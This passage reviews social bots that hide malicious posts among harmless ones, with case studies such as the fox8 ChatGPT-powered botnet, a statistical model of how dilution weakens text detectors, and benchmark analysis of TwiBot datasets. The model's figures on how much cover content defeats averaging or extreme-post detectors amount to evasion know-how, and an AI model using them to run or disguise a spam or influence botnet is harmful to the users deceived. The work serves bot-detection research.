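The clearest case of copying is a botnet that posted passages from *Star Wars* novels. Echeverria and Zhou (2017) describe in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter* how they found it by accident. While plotting the locations of tweets from a random sample of users, they noticed two rectangles, one over Europe and one over North America, filled with tweets from deserts and open sea.

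Researchers eventually identified 356,957 accounts in one Twitter botnet, all created in June and July 2013. Each had posted at most eleven tweets, and every tweet was a random passage from one of at least eleven novels, often cut off in the middle of a word. The only additions were stray hash signs and hashtags meant to attract followers. None of the tweets contained a link, and the accounts never mentioned or retweeted anyone.

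None of this text is malicious, so a detector of malicious content would have nothing to find. If the accounts did harm, they did it by following other users. Many followed the same few outside users, which would fit the sale of fake followers.

Echeverria and Zhou argue that quoting novels defeats detectors that look for machine-made language, since a person wrote every sentence. This is right for a single account, which might belong to a fan, but the bots were easy to recognise as a group once the researchers had examples. A basic classifier that only counts words separated 3,000 of the bots from 9,000 probable humans with over 99% accuracy, because all the bots drew on one fictional world.

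The same research group then found a botnet that posted almost no harmless tweets alongside its spam. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes more than 500,000 accounts created in February and March 2012. The accounts posted an average of 4.74 tweets each, nearly all within two minutes of creation, and never posted again. Of the 2.8 million tweets, 97.6% contained a link, and most of the links belonged to two spam campaigns.

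About 300,000 of these bots disappeared between September 2015 and September 2016, but more than half a million were still on Twitter over four years after the attack. Their timelines were almost entirely spam. A bot's survival is therefore weak evidence that its cover posts worked. Twitter may have overlooked these accounts because they had stopped posting.

### Bought retweets

Researchers can also obtain bots by paying for them. Golbeck set up a Twitter account with no followers, posted eighteen deliberately dull tweets and bought 100 retweets for each. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022) examined the accounts that delivered the retweets, 862 of which were still live. It also examined 5,332 suspended accounts, which Golbeck had found by checking other tweets that the same type of bot as the live ones had promoted.

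Retweets made up 91% of what the live accounts posted, compared with 34% for a group of human users. A retweet repeats another person's words, so most of the text a detector analyzes in a bot's timeline was written by the vendor's customers. Counting every retweet as paid gives a malicious share of about 0.9. The true share is lower by an unknown amount, because some retweets date from before the accounts joined the scheme.

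The harmless posts on these accounts probably came from their real owners. Most of the accounts were created between 2009 and 2013 but began retweeting heavily only in March 2017. The collected data include 31,847 original tweets that 322 of them posted before that month. During the retweeting period, 33 users wrote that someone had hacked their account, and one of them asked how to get rid of 2,000 unwanted tweets. By September the retweeting had almost stopped.

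This kind of cover needs neither copying nor a language model. It also makes a single label for the whole account misleading, as Elmas and colleagues point out, because the account belonged to a person before it spent about six months as a bot. A classifier had labelled 797 of the live accounts for an earlier dataset, and it marked 133 of them as human.

The suspended accounts look different. Someone created 3,750 of them within four days in October 2013, and none of their owners complained of hacking. Seventeen of them shared quotations from famous people, as the political bots in Rome did. The true number is probably higher, because Elmas and colleagues had only about 1% of these accounts' tweets.

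### Generated posts on the fox8 botnet

The best-known botnet that posted generated text was discovered because its operator was careless. ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock phrase, and a badly supervised bot might post the refusal. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) therefore searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

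In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three quarters probably belonged to people who were quoting ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer noticed that several of the others linked to the same three websites, and they collected all 1,140 accounts that did so. They named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. The sites posed as news outlets, took all their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

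The bots used selfies taken from Instagram and other sites, and their profiles often mentioned cryptocurrency. On average, 26% of their posts were original tweets, 36% were replies, and 38% were retweets or quotes. This mix varied widely among human accounts but was similar across the bots, which led Yang and Menczer to suspect that one program with fixed probabilities decided what each bot did next. The bots also followed one another and sometimes replied to each other in conversations.

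About 3% of the bots' tweets linked to one of the three sites. That is four or five links for an account with 150 tweets, which is close to the average. This is the closest figure to a malicious share measured in any case here, but it is only a lower bound because the bots also boosted cryptocurrency accounts and posted hostile comments. Of the 1,205 refusals the bots published by mistake, 81% answered requests for harmful content. Yang and Menczer warn against reading that as the share of harmful posts overall, because harmful requests are much more likely than harmless ones to be refused.

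They also could not establish how much of the rest ChatGPT had written. The refusals certainly came from a language model, but the other tweets contain no such proof, and the machine-text detectors they tried were inconclusive. Given how the botnet worked, most of the replies and original tweets were probably generated. Even so, fox8 was much better than the earlier field data, a set of 23 Twitter accounts that openly said they were bots and posted text from GPT-2 and older techniques.

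### Bots that reply to keywords

Some bots reword their malicious posts to try to avoid detection. In *TBTrackerX*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues used a decoy account on X to attract accounts that reply automatically to posts containing certain words. During March 2024, the decoy posted short messages, such as a request for help with a cryptocurrency wallet, each containing one of ten keywords. It drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts.

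Some replies offered harmless services such as logo design. Most came from scammers, including fake support staff who gave a contact email address, sellers of illegal drugs, and people who promised gifts. About half of the scam accounts were less than three months old. In the fake support campaigns, 1,031 of 2,019 replies had the contact address in brackets, which suggests that software had inserted it into a template.

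Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the bots systematically paraphrase. They used the language model RoBERTa to measure how similar in meaning the replies within a campaign were, and they also measured how many words the replies shared. Most pairs scored above 0.90 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, but had few words in common. Replies from the harmless freelancers showed the same high similarity, so that measure does not separate scammers from people who answer the same request. The bracketed addresses are better evidence of automation.

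Akhtar and colleagues collected each account's 100 most recent replies to other users, so the malicious share of whole timelines is unknown. An account could also have posted ordinary tweets as cover. By December 2024, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the accounts in each kind of scam, far more than the share Twitter suspended of the newer bots of 2017. The two rates are hard to compare because the platform, its rules and the scams had all changed.

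### Only caught bots can be described

The cases differ as much in how researchers found the accounts as in what the accounts posted.

| Accounts | How researchers found them | Harmless posts | Malicious share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spammers of 2011 | Malicious links in more than 10% of tweets | Famous quotations in the one example | Above 0.1 by selection |
| Political retweeters | Retweeted the same candidate | Quotations, songs, videos | Not reported |
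| App promoters | Used the same hashtag | Neutral messages | Not reported, probably low |
| Amazon advertisers | Posted suspicious product links | Neutral messages | Not reported, possibly high |
| Star Wars botnet | Impossible locations | Copied from novels | 0 in the text |
| Bursty botnet | Posted only just after creation | Almost none | About 0.98 |
| Bought retweeters, live | Purchase of retweets | Probably the real owners' tweets | At most about 0.9 |
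| fox8 | Published refusals, then shared websites | Apparently generated | At least 0.03 |
| Keyword reply bots | Decoy account | Not studied | Unknown |

The way researchers find bots can badly distort their estimate of how many dilute heavily. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bots, half have a malicious share of 0.3 and half have a share of 0.05. A researcher collects 40 posts from each and, like Yang and colleagues, keeps the accounts with more than 10% malicious posts. Nearly all of the first 500 pass, but only about 24 of the second 500 do, because an account needs at least five malicious posts to pass. The researcher would conclude that about 5% of bots dilute heavily, when half do.

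Other methods also miss some botnets. Searching for published refusals finds only those whose operators failed to filter them out, which is why Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". The groups in Cresci-2017 were found because many accounts promoted the same thing, so a bot working alone, or one whose operator gave every account a different task, would not have appeared. These samples probably understate how much bots dilute malicious posts with harmless ones, because the accounts were usually found through their malicious posts.

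However, failing to find bots does not prove that they mix in many harmless posts. Gallwitz and Kreil found no social bots, which could mean that the bots are well hidden or that there are few of them. Collecting more accounts with the same detectors would not show which is true. Buying bots' services and setting up decoys can work better for the kinds of bots these methods reach, because they identify an account by a service it delivered or a reply it sent, whatever else it has posted.

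## Why mixing weakens a text signal: the statistics

We can use a small statistical model to show how much harder detection becomes when bots mix in a given amount of harmless posts, and for which kinds of malicious post, even without knowing how many bots do this.

### The model

A post-level classifier gives every post a score, and higher scores are more suspicious. In the statistical model, posts by genuine users score 0 on average and malicious posts score *d* on average. Both kinds of score follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is independent of the others. An account has *n* posts, of which *m* = ε*n* are malicious and the rest are cover posts. We assume for now that the operator copies the cover posts from real people, so they also score 0 on average.

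The number *d* measures how clearly this classifier's scores separate malicious posts from harmless ones. The AUC for single posts is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A *d* of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a *d* of 4 gives 0.998.

### Averaging

The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, called its standard error. Averages for genuine accounts scatter around 0, while averages for bots scatter around ε*d*, because only the malicious share contributes anything. The gap between the two groups, measured in standard errors, is

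separation = ε*d* / (1/√*n*) = ε*d*√*n*

Separation grows in proportion to the malicious share, ε, but only with the square root of the number of posts. If ε falls from 1 to 0.1, the detector needs 100 times as many posts to get the same separation. To catch 90% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts, it needs a separation of about 3.6. With *d* = 1, that takes 13 posts if every post is malicious, 1,300 at a malicious share of 0.1, and 130,000 at a share of 0.01.

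Since ε = *m*/*n*, the separation also equals *md*/√*n*. If the invented gardener's account grows from ten posts to forty and still has only two malicious ones, the separation halves.

### Flagging any extreme post

A detector can avoid averaging by flagging an account if any of its posts scores above a high threshold. The two rules can be compared on accounts with 200 posts, with each rule set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine accounts.

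The first example is a bot with 20 malicious posts out of 200 and *d* = 1. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by at least 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so averaging flags accounts whose mean score is at least 2.33 standard errors above 0. The bot's expected mean score is 0.1 × 1 × √200 = 1.41 standard errors above 0. It is flagged only if random variation adds at least another 0.91, which happens for 18% of such bots.

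For the extreme-post rule, the threshold *t* must be high enough that all 200 posts of a genuine account stay below it 99% of the time, so Φ(*t*)^200 = 0.99, which gives Φ(*t*) = 0.99995 and *t* = 3.89. Malicious posts have an average score of 1, so a malicious post must score 2.89 above that average to exceed the threshold, which has a 0.19% chance of happening. With twenty malicious posts, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about 4%. Including the cover posts, which each have a small chance of exceeding it, raises the total to about 5%.

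A bot with only two malicious posts, but with *d* = 4, has a separation of 0.01 × 4 × √200 = 0.57. Averaging catches 4% of such bots, not much more than the 1% of genuine accounts it flags by mistake. But each malicious post has a 54% chance of scoring above 3.89. The chance that both fail to do so is 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, so the extreme-post rule catches 79% of these bots.

| Malicious posts among 200 | *d* | Caught by averaging | Caught by the extreme-post rule |
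| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 18% | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 79% |

Averaging depends only on the product of *m* and *d*, so its figure is the same in the first three rows. Mixing therefore hides faint signals well but blatant posts badly, as long as the detector examines posts one by one. The political retweeters in Cresci-2017 are probably closer to the first row than to the last, since sincere supporters also retweet the same candidate.

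The table assumes that each account has a fixed number of malicious posts. If each post is instead malicious at random with probability ε, the figures in the first row barely change, but the 79% in the last row falls to 67%, mostly because 13% of those accounts would have no malicious posts to detect.

Adding harmless posts also weakens the extreme-post rule, though more slowly. A genuine account with 2,000 posts has ten times as many chances to produce an extreme post as one with 200, so the threshold has to rise to 4.42 to avoid flagging more genuine accounts. The rule then catches 57% of bots with two malicious posts at *d* = 4, while averaging catches less than 2%.

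### Good words in spam filters

Email filters had the same weakness years earlier. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured it on two filters trained on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. They add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold, so harmless words can offset spam words.

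Lowd and Meek set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer with no feedback from the filter needed 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because much spam already contained them. The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam, but its accuracy on ordinary mail was no guide to its robustness, because it relied more heavily on a few words. On a scale where added words with weights totaling −1 let half of the blocked spam through, its most negative word weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for the other filter.

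Good words hurt a detector more than randomly copied cover posts do, because the good words' negative weights cancel the evidence, while the copied posts score 0 on average and only dilute it.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, proposed a reply. Multiple-instance learning trains on bags of items with one label for each bag, and assumes that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is. The method comes from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and binds to a protein if any one of them fits. Jorgensen and colleagues split each email into parts, estimated the probability *p_i* that part *i* is spam, and combined the parts as

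P(spam) = 1 − (1 − *p_1*)(1 − *p_2*) … (1 − *p_k*)

A part full of harmless words has a *p_i* near 0 and leaves the product almost unchanged.

They tested this on 36,674 emails in chronological order, training on each batch and testing on the next, and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches. With precision held at 0.9, recall fell from 0.986 to 0.567 for ordinary logistic regression, but only from 0.963 to 0.927 for the best multiple-instance version, which sorted words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups. Cutting each email in half instead worked much less well, with recall falling to 0.673. The best version did worse than logistic regression on unaltered mail, with an AUC of 0.946 compared with 0.981. Even the best version failed for practical purposes in an extreme test in which the spammer knew the training data and every word the filter used.

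An account is easier to split than an email because it already consists of posts. Multiple-instance learning also suits bot datasets, which label accounts rather than posts, because one suspicious post is enough to explain an account's label.

However, the formula can wrongly flag people who post a lot. If a classifier gives each of a person's harmless posts a probability of 0.10, the formula makes the account 65% likely to be a bot after ten posts and 98.5% likely after forty. A usable version must either learn probabilities very close to 0 for ordinary posts or adjust for the number of posts, just as the extreme-post threshold must rise with *n*.

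### Between the average and the extreme

When ten of a bot's 200 posts are malicious, with *d* = 2, counting the posts that score above a moderate threshold works better than averaging or the extreme-post rule. In 200 genuine posts, about 4.6 should score above 2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The bot should have 9.3, which is 2.3 standard deviations more, whereas its average score is only 1.4 standard errors too high. Flagging accounts with at least 11 such posts catches 31% of these bots, compared with 18% for averaging and 27% for the extreme-post rule, and wrongly flags only 0.7% of genuine accounts.

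The difficulty is choosing the threshold without knowing *m* or *d*. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a statistic that tries many thresholds. The idea goes back to the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist pleased to have 11 significant results out of 250 tests, when chance alone should produce 12.5. Applied to posts, if *N* of them pass a threshold that a genuine post passes with probability *p*, the statistic is

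HC = (*N* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

and higher criticism takes its largest value over all the thresholds. Its cut-off for flagging an account must be stricter than for a single threshold fixed in advance, because trying many gives chance more opportunities. In a sample of 200 posts it could therefore do worse than the 31% above.

Donoho and Jin's model is the same as the mixing model here, except that each observation is malicious at random. They let *n* grow without limit while the malicious share shrinks as ε = *n*^−β and the malicious score grows as *d* = √(2*r* log *n*). When *r* is below 1, the average malicious post scores no higher than the highest genuine ones. When β is above 1/2, the number of malicious posts grows more slowly than √*n*, and Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the tests, fails. The extreme-post rule is as good as any when β is at least 3/4, that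 is, when there are no more than about *n*^(1/4) malicious posts. For 200 posts, √*n* is about 14 and *n*^(1/4) about 4, so the bot with ten malicious posts falls between the two, where neither method is ideal.

Higher criticism succeeds throughout this range wherever any test could, without being told ε or *d*. Detection is possible in principle when *r* exceeds

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
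- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Every method fails below that boundary. If two of 200 posts are malicious, β is 0.87 and the boundary corresponds to a *d* of about 2.1.

These results are a poor guide to accounts of ordinary size. For ten malicious posts in 200, the boundary is at *d* = 0.83, but even at *d* = 2 each of the three rules catches less than a third of the bots. Donoho and Jin say the samples needed near the boundary can be enormous, and their simulation used a million observations, a thousand of them with a raised mean of 2.04. The theory is more useful for showing which kind of rule to try.

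Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, tested higher criticism on real sentences. They looked for a few human sentences in articles otherwise written by a language model, the reverse of finding a few machine sentences among human ones. A second language model measured how predictable each sentence was, and the method compared this with the predictability of machine-written sentences of the same length. The method had some power to detect mixing when 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were human. It was also more accurate than a rule that used only the most suspicious sentence, and than a classifier trained on embeddings of whole articles.

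In a smaller test, a person edited 18 machine-written biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. All 18 scored higher after editing. With the better of two scoring models, the method flagged 12 of the edited versions at the 5% level, but it also flagged three of the unedited ones, when about one would be expected. Kashtan and Kipnis left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, roughly the length of many social media posts, because the score was useless on them.

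Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, reached a similar conclusion about watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a model's provider adds to its text. Existing watermark detectors add up evidence over all the words. Li and colleagues proved that no such detector reaches the best possible detection boundary when human edits dilute the pattern. A relative of higher criticism does reach it. The effect of edits also depends on which words change. In their experiments, replacing a random 5% of the tokens in 400-token texts with synonyms lowered an existing detector's catch rate from 87.8% to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% that carried the strongest signal lowered it to 30.2%.

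### Why the source of the cover matters

So far the cover posts have been copies of human posts, which give no evidence of machine authorship. Posts written by a language model may give some. If generated cover posts score *g* on average, the separation for averaging becomes

√*n* ((1 − ε)*g* + ε*d*)

Setting *g* = 0 gives the earlier formula. Good words correspond to a negative *g*. When *g* is positive, cover posts help the detector, and even a tiny *g* matters because there are so many cover posts. The next table again uses 20 malicious posts with *d* = 1 and sets *g* to 0.1, which gives an AUC of 0.53 on single posts, barely better than guessing.

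| Cover | 200 posts in all | 2,000 posts in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied (*g* = 0) | Separation 1.41, 18% caught | Separation 0.45, 3% caught |
| Generated (*g* = 0.1) | Separation 2.69, 64% caught | Separation 4.87, 99% caught |

Generated cover cannot reduce the separation to almost nothing, as copied cover can. With a fixed number *m* of malicious posts, the formula can be rewritten as *g*√*n* + *m*(*d* − *g*)/√*n*. The first term grows with the number of posts and the second shrinks, but their product stays fixed at *gm*(*d* − *g*). So if *d* is larger than *g*, their sum is at least 2√(*gm*(*d* − *g*)), which is 2.68 here. Beyond a certain point, extra generated posts make the account easier to catch.

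The values of *g* and *d* depend on what the classifier detects. A perfect detector of malicious content would score generated cover the same as human posts, so *g* would be 0 and generated cover would hide malicious posts as well as copied cover does. A machine-text detector scores all generated posts alike. If a language model writes everything on the account, *d* equals *g* and the separation is *g*√*n*, regardless of the malicious share. But such a detector would also flag people who use a language model to polish their own posts.

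### Whether enough posts always settle it

The growth with √*n* suggests that a detector with enough posts could recognise any machine author, however human its style. Theorists studying machine text have debated this using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

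For a single text, a detector's false positive rate and the share of machine texts it misses must add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) explains that when both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is therefore ½(1 − TV), which approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss, as machine text becomes more like human text. A TV of 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.6.

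Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this limit for one text and reply that a detector often has many. Their motivating example is a Twitter account. If the human and machine sources differ by TV = δ, the TV between *collections* of *n* independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. They give the number of texts needed for an AUC of *A* as being of the order of

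(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − *A*))

Halving δ thus quadruples the number of texts. Detection remains possible as long as the sources are not identical.

This result assumes that all the texts come from a single source, but a mixed account's posts come from two. If a share ε of the posts come from the machine source and the rest from the human one, the distance between the account and a genuine user falls from δ to εδ. The required number of posts then rises by a factor of 1/ε², as it does with averaging. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 times as many posts.

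Chakraborty and colleagues state 1/δ² as a requirement for any two sources, which is too strong. Suppose a machine writes exactly like a person, except that one post in ten contains a giveaway no person would write, such as a published refusal. Then δ is 0.1, but 23 posts include at least one giveaway 91% of the time, and the detector raises no false alarms. The number of posts needed here grows with 1/δ instead of 1/δ². The 1/δ² rate applies when the evidence is spread thinly over many posts. Faint and blatant malicious posts differ in the same way.

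Their experiments show the same general trend. In one, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the second text only doubled the evidence, the normal model would predict about 0.81, so something else, perhaps the rebuilt training set, must have contributed. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) found that a machine-text detector also improves on real accounts when it has more posts per account.

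Generated text may itself be a mixture. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) treats a machine text as containing a share of sentences that are indistinguishable from human ones, and finds that detection needs the least text when this share is zero. If an account hides malicious posts among generated harmless ones, its text signal would then be weakened both by the harmless posts and by the human-like sentences in them.

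### What the model leaves out

The most serious simplification is treating posts as independent. People have steady habits, and some always write in a way that a classifier scores as slightly suspicious. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes the related point that when some students' natural writing overlaps with machine output, a detector given one text from each student can reduce false accusations only by missing more cases. Collecting several samples from each person may help, but only if the detector uses them to learn what is normal for that person.

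Even a small correlation between a person's posts limits how much averaging helps. If the scores of any two posts by the same person have correlation ρ, the standard error of the average is √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*), which never falls below √ρ. With ρ = 0.04, 200 posts give the same standard error as about 22 independent ones. The share of bots caught in the first row of the earlier table falls from 18% to about 3%, and even an unlimited number of posts would not raise it above 3.4%. The requirement of 100 times as many posts can therefore be optimistic, since sometimes no number of posts is enough.

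Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts and find that detection remains possible but requires more texts. They assume that topics are independent, so each new topic adds evidence. A lasting personal style does not average out across topics. Kashtan and Kipnis note that dependence between neighbouring sentences does little harm to higher criticism, while other kinds of dependence can reduce its power. They recommend setting the cut-off using complete genuine documents, which for accounts would mean whole timelines of real people.

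**Odd posts by genuine people.** The extreme-post rule relies on genuine posts rarely looking blatant. In the model, only one in 20,000 passes the threshold of 3.89, but real users quote scams to warn their friends, joke about them and advertise their own businesses. If one genuine post in 1,000 passed the threshold, the rule would flag 18% of genuine accounts with 200 posts instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% would take a higher threshold, which would reduce the 79% in the earlier table. The spread of the malicious scores also matters. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that letting the rare scores have a different spread from the rest has a surprisingly large effect on what a test can detect.

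The model keeps *d* fixed, but operators can reword malicious posts, as the scam accounts in TBTrackerX apparently did. Rewording lowers *d* and moves an account from the part of the table where the extreme-post rule works to the part where nothing works well. For the same classifier, *d* may then change every month. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, frequently retraining the spam filter was an effective response, especially when the newest examples had more weight.

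Mixing also reduces the operator's reach. If an account that posted only malicious content cuts its malicious share to 0.1 without posting more often, it delivers a tenth as many malicious posts. To make up the difference, the operator needs ten times as many posts or accounts, and either increase can show up in account metadata or in patterns across accounts.

The number of harmless posts needed to hide malicious ones also depends on the detector. If the detector sets a fixed limit on the share of tweets with links, as in the calculation by Yang and colleagues, an operator who doubles the number of malicious posts must double the total. If it averages the whole timeline and allows for its length, the separation is *md*/√*n*, so an operator who doubles *m*, the number of malicious posts, must quadruple *n*, the total, to stay equally hidden. For example, an operator with 20 malicious posts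 in a timeline of 200 would need a timeline of 800 to hide 40. This halves the malicious share, and with it the chance that any given reader sees a malicious post.

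## What benchmark comparisons show

Text-based detectors score much lower on newer datasets than on older ones, as we would expect if bots have mixed in more harmless posts over the years. But the datasets also differ in how researchers found the accounts, who labelled them and how many bots are in the test set. Any of these differences can lower scores even if the bots post nothing harmless.

### Thirty-five detectors on nine datasets

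The largest comparison comes from the TwiBot-22 paper. Feng and colleagues rebuilt 35 published detectors and ran each one five times on every dataset that had the information it needed. Only four of the nine datasets include tweet text. The study's main text-only detector uses RoBERTa to turn an account's tweets and profile description into vectors, which a small neural network then classifies.

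Each cell below gives accuracy and then F1. The last two rows are for simple programs that ignore the accounts, so their scores follow from the share of bots in each dataset or test set.

| Detector | What it uses | Cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | Text | 97.2%, 0.94 | 75.5%, 0.73 | 72.1%, 0.21 |
| T5, another language model | Text | 96.4%, 0.92 | 73.5%, 0.71 | 72.1%, 0.20 |
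| Wei and Nguyen's network | Text | 89.3%, 0.78 | 71.3%, 0.57 | 70.2%, 0.54 |
| SGBot | Account metadata | 92.1%, 0.95 | 81.6%, 0.85 | 75.1%, 0.37 |
| BotRGCN | Text, metadata, follow graph | No graph data | 85.8%, 0.87 | 79.7%, 0.58 |
| Call every account a bot | Nothing | 75.8%, 0.86 | 54.1%, 0.70 | 29.4%, 0.45 |
| Call every account human | Nothing | 24.2%, 0 | 45.9%, 0 | 70.6%, 0 |

RoBERTa's accuracy is 22 points lower on TwiBot-20 than on Cresci-2017, and another three points lower on TwiBot-22, where it is barely more accurate than a program that never flags an account as a bot.

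The F1 scores need care because some appear to be for humans and others for bots. About 76% of the accounts in Cresci-2017 are bots, so RoBERTa's accuracy of 97.2% implies an F1 of at least 0.98 for bots. Its reported 0.94 makes sense only as an F1 for humans. The F1 of 0.57 for Wei and Nguyen's network on TwiBot-20 is probably also for humans. The TwiBot-20 paper, published a year earlier by many of the same researchers, reports the same accuracy for the network, 71.3%, but an F1 of 0.75. On TwiBot-22, RoBERTa's F1 of 0.21 can only be for bots.

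Rebuilding a detector can also change it a great deal. Kudugunta and Ferrara's detector scored 81.7% on TwiBot-20 in the earlier paper and 59.6% in the later one. The later version used no text, so the two papers effectively tested different detectors.

### How many bots are in the test set

*BotUmc* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29.4% of the accounts in TwiBot-22's test set are bots, so a program that labels every account human would be 70.6% accurate on it. In the whole dataset, 86% of accounts are labeled human, but using that figure as the baseline would wrongly put every scored detector below it. The best detector reached 79.7%, and six of the 35 have no score because they could not process a dataset of that size. NameBot, which looks only at usernames, scored exactly 70.6%, with an F1 of 0.005.

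Feng and colleagues describe their split into training, validation and test accounts as random. A random split of a million accounts would put very nearly 14% bots in each part, so the split must have been made some other way. *MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) drew 2,000 bots and 2,000 humans from TwiBot-22 and recorded which part of the original split each account came from. The training part supplied 39% of the bots and 75% of the humans, and the test part supplied 21% of the bots and 8% of the humans. If the accounts were drawn at random, bots make up about 8% of the training accounts and 29% of the test accounts, in line with the figure from BotUmc.

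Bots are more common in the test set than in the training set, and this mismatch lowers F1. For example, if a detector learns from the training accounts and gives an account a 17% chance of being a bot, the same evidence in the test set implies a chance of about 50%. A detector that flags only accounts it scores above 50% will therefore miss many bots that it correctly ranked as suspicious.

RoBERTa's scores fit this explanation. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 12% of the bots and 3% of the humans. Wei and Nguyen's network had lower accuracy but flagged about 59% of the bots and 25% of the humans, assuming its F1 here refers to bots. If account scores follow normal distributions, as in the statistical model, the average bot and the average human are about 0.7 standard deviations apart for RoBERTa and 0.9 for the older network. The two detectors therefore differ much more in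 their thresholds for flagging an account than in how well they separate bots from humans.

*CSC* (2026) compares graph, text and tabular detectors. It chooses its settings using only the validation accounts, on the grounds that TwiBot-22 results are sensitive to the threshold at which a detector flags an account.

The unusual test set doesn't explain the whole decline, though. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives a gap of about 3.7 standard deviations on Cresci-2017, roughly 1.5 on TwiBot-20 and 0.7 on TwiBot-22. These rough figures suggest that the text signal really is weaker in the newer datasets, and that it weakened more between TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 than the three-point drop in accuracy implies.

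### What the follow graph adds

The five most accurate detectors on TwiBot-20 all use the follow graph. So do the top five on TwiBot-22, although a detector that uses only profiles ties for fifth. Most of these detectors are graph neural networks, which update each account's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. An account with harmless-looking posts can therefore still end up with a vector close to those of the bots around it.

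Sorting by F1 changes the ranking. The highest F1 on TwiBot-22 is 0.59, from a 2017 detector that combines account properties with tweet content and uses no graph. BotRGCN is second with 0.58, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

Graph-based detectors also use text and metadata, so their lead over RoBERTa does not show how much the graph helps. To measure that, Feng and colleagues removed the graph part from six detectors. BotRGCN and a related detector, RGT, take the same inputs, so without the graph they become the same model, which is 82.6% accurate on TwiBot-20. With the graph, BotRGCN reached 85.7% and RGT 86.6%. RoBERTa scored 75.5% from text alone, so profile data seems to contribute about seven points and the graph three or four.

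On TwiBot-22, removing the graph lowered BotRGCN's accuracy from 79.7% to 75.4% and its F1 from 0.58 to 0.41. RGT lost only about a point of accuracy and 0.02 of F1. The accuracy of the other four detectors changed by less than four points, and without the graph two of them did slightly better on one of the datasets. So the graph helps the best detector a good deal, but it doesn't always improve results.

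### Who made the labels

The labels of TwiBot-22 may favour graph-based detectors because graph-based classifiers helped produce them. Feng and colleagues used 800 of their expert-labelled accounts to train seven classifiers, including three graph neural networks (GCN, GAT and R-GCN). They combined the classifiers' verdicts with eight hand-written rules, discarded each classifier's least certain 40%, and trained a final network on the result to label all one million accounts. The three most accurate detectors on TwiBot-22 were BotRGCN, which is built on R-GCN, followed by GAT and GCN.

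In the paper's appendix, Feng and colleagues leave out one ingredient of the labeling at a time to check how much the labels depend on it. Between 0.5% and 9.5% of all labels changed, but the number of bots changed proportionally much more, because most accounts are labeled human under any scheme. There were about 127,000 bots with everything included, and the number ranged from 81,000 without one of the classifiers to 186,000 without another. Leaving out the spam keywords gave 157,000.

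They also tested six detectors against expert judgements. On the 1,000 accounts that experts had labelled at the start, BotRGCN had an F1 of 0.66, while GAT and the metadata-based SGBot both had 0.47. Most of those accounts were training data for the labelling classifiers, so a separate set of 500 expert-labelled accounts is the fairer test. On that set, BotRGCN had an F1 of 0.55, GAT 0.30 and SGBot 0.26. BotRGCN therefore still leads, but GAT's lead over SGBot is much smaller than on the main benchmark. The experts came from the research group that designed BotRGCN, and the test included no text-only detector.

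The spam keywords used to label bots probably affect the results of text-based detectors too. A keyword rule adds accounts with blatant wording to the labeled bots, which makes the bots as a group easier for a text-based detector to find. The rule is less likely to label a bot whose malicious posts are worded like ordinary ones.

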